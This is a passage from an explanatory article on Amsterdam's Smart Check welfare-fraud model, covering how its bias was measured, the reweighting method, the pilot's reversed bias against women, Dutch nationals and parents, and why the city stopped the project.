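| Not worth investigating and not flagged | 393 | 226 |

The model was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, whether or not they were worth investigating. It flagged 59% of the non-Dutch applicants who were worth investigating, compared with 44% of the Dutch ones. But a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were labeled as worth investigating, so the flags on them were more often correct.

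Equalizing the false positive share would not have treated innocent applicants equally at these base rates. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, matching the Dutch share, it would have wrongly flagged 137 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. Their false positive rate would have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

For a model that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals, data scientists at the City of Amsterdam had used a different measure, the false positive rate, because they wanted innocent people to face the same risk of an investigation. They considered a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25 acceptable. The first version of Smart Check had a ratio of 1.70. Even if it had met the city's goal for welfare, equal false positive shares, the ratio would have been 1.31, which is still outside the range accepted for holiday rentals.

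All of this depends on the labels, which the city knew were subjective. If past investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference between 47% and 60% would come from their bias. The handbook tells developers to look for other approaches if they can't trust their labels.

The team also measured the bias of the caseworkers the model would replace, which few organizations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's bias.

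### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. It used reweighting, a method that makes some training examples count more than others. The standard version goes like this:

1. Count the examples with each combination of group and label.
2. Calculate how many there would be if group and label were unrelated.
3. Divide the second number by the first to get a weight for each combination.
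4. Retrain the model, multiplying the loss on each example by its weight.

Suppose there are 1,000 past investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one. Of these, 270 Western cases (45%) and 240 non-Western cases (60%) were worth investigating, or 51% overall. If nationality made no difference, the same overall rate would give 306 Western cases and 204 non-Western ones worth investigating.

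| Group and label | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

*Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that a higher weight on an example increases the penalty for getting it wrong. Wrongly flagging a harmless non-Western case now carries 1.23 times its previous penalty, and wrongly flagging a harmless Western case carries 0.89 times its previous penalty. Training therefore pushes the model to avoid the first mistake even if it makes the second more often.

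In the city's tests, reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The team hadn't tried to correct any other bias, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

The gap in false discovery rates grew, and the first model's published figures suggest why. If the city had removed only wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants until their share dropped to 13.70%, the false discovery rate would have fallen to 28% for them and stayed at 40% for Dutch applicants.

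A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off "mathematically guaranteed". But reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it was unlikely to narrow several together.

Reweighting also made the model less fair to parents. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the gap widened. This is probably because nationality was not one of the model's inputs. Reweighting could only change how much the model counted features such as earlier benefits or the number of addresses, and this affected everyone with the same features.

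The city didn't notice, because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children. It had reason to check, since its old Fraud Scorecard had used parenthood as a risk factor and a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam had turned out to be biased against parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and ethics researcher who advised the city, warned that reweighting might make the model fair to migrants on average but not to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighborhoods. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of migrant men and 25% of migrant women. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 15%, which could match the rate for everyone else. The results the city later shared with journalists divided applicants by one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether this happened.

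### The pilot

The city told members of its elected council about Smart Check in March 2023, when the project was already four years old. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its approval. The pilot began soon afterward and covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It was again more likely to wrongly flag parents than others.

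De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. But the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate, and in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot with an "enormous bias".

### Why the bias may have reversed

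The threshold was probably too low. About half of the past investigations had found a real problem. Suppose that, among those investigations, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem. If only 7% of new applicants had a problem, and they otherwise resembled the people in the training data, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. To restore the 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This could explain why the model flagged so many people, but not why so many of its mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals.

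The applicants may also have changed. The team had tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, during the pandemic, and ran the pilot in 2023. The city's handbook mentions COVID-19 as an event that can make older data less useful for prediction. Reweighting had balanced the errors for the earlier applicants, but that balance might not hold for people with different jobs, savings and housing.

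Inconsistent labels could have had a similar effect. In the pilot, as in the training data, someone had to judge whether each flagged application was worth investigating. If staff were more forgiving of mistakes by women and Dutch nationals, more of the flags on those groups would count as wrong. Caseworkers' own wrong flags had also fallen more often on these groups, which suggests this may have happened. The model probably didn't just copy the caseworkers, because the first version had learned from the same past investigations and was biased in the opposite direction.

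The reversal looks large, but it could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 110 of the women and 90 of the men, a difference of 22%. If the model treated both equally, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight. At the same error rates, the city would have needed about 2,700 applications for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Another year at the pilot's pace would have brought in more than 2,700.

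These explanations are compatible, and there is no good way to separate them now. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the team would have needed new data to find out whether the bias remained. Collecting it would have meant more testing on people whom a wrong flag could harm.

One worry about the city's choice of measure matters less in real use. If 5% of one group and 9% of another are worth investigating, then 95% and 91% are not, so equal false positive shares imply nearly equal false positive rates. The two measures differed in the earlier figures mainly because the base rates were so high. The false discovery rate can still differ greatly between groups when base rates are low.

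### Two accounts of the results

The account on Openresearch.amsterdam, which is closer to the city's point of view, describes a more successful pilot than the journalists do.

| | Openresearch.amsterdam | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Appeared better than the old method | No better at finding real problems |
| Wrong flags | Fewer than before | Too many, with more investigations overall |
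| Bias | Inconclusive | Against women and Dutch nationals |

The two accounts of bias are compatible because the journalists described the gaps they measured, while the city asked whether those gaps proved discrimination. With 1,600 applications, "inconclusive" was a reasonable answer, but it wasn't good enough for a city that had promised to prevent discrimination.

The claims about wrong flags are harder to reconcile, because the number of wrong flags can't fall if the total rises and the share that are wrong stays the same. If caseworkers had flagged 7% of 1,600 applications, or 112, and half of those flags had been wrong, they would have made 56 mistakes. A model that flagged 200 people and was right equally often would have made 100. The city may have counted only the cases that remained after an employee checked the model's flags, but its account doesn't make this clear.

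The journalists' accounts also differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process, leaving the city with no direct comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers depends on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

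Some of the published dates are probably errors. The Algorithm Register lists the pilot as running from April to July 2023. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, puts the end of the project in the fall of 2024, although Lighthouse's other accounts give November 2023. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the presentation of the final evaluation to February 2023, before the pilot had started, so the correct year is presumably 2024. The city council accepted the decision to stop the project on April 17, 2024.

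The city last changed its register entry in September 2025. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention that the bias came back.

### What the journalists could check

Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents and code in January 2023. In other cities it had fought for more than a year to get such material, but Amsterdam handed it over immediately. At the time, officials were confident they had built a fair system.

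The journalists couldn't tell from the code alone how often the model was wrong about each group, and European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The totals covered gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, before and after reweighting. The journalists confirmed the bias the city had found and discovered a bias against parents.

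This arrangement gave outsiders much more information than they had about Perspective or the commercial face classifiers, without exposing anyone's welfare file. But they had to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched confidential city reports. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

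### What each review changed

| Review | When | What it found | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | March 2022 | Age discrimination, disproportionate use of personal data, too little democratic control | The city removed some variables but continued |
| City's test of the first model | May 2022 | Bias against men and people with a migration background | The city reweighted the data for nationality only |
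| De Zwart's advice | 2023 | Possible bias against overlapping groups, and no proven need for the model | The pilot went ahead, and he advised ending the project in November |
| City's analysis of the pilot | Late 2023 | Reversed bias and no clear benefit | The city stopped the project |
| Journalists' analysis | Published in 2025 | Bias against parents and a wider gap in false discovery rates | None on the decision to stop, which the city had already made |

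The city's own measurements most directly influenced the design and, later, the decision to stop. They were also the narrowest, because they covered only the groups the team had thought to include. The journalists looked at a broader list of groups, but their results came too late to protect any parents in the pilot.

De Zwart gave his final advice in early November 2023, weeks before Groot Wassink's announcement. Both cited the risk of unequal treatment, but the pilot results could have led to the same decision without his advice.

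The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted about 20 months after asking for it, though not for all the reasons it had given. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the project's development. That is fair about the removed variables, but if the pilot had gone well, the city could have kept scoring every applicant's personal data over the council's objections. The city discontinued the council in 2024.

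Stopping in March 2022 would have saved part of the roughly €500,000 the city estimates it spent, plus some or all of a €35,000 contract with Deloitte. IJmker and other council members wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. But the city might then never have measured its caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet wasn't surprised by that bias and said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

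When Smart Check ended, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that by returning to this process, the city was also choosing to accept a biased one. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
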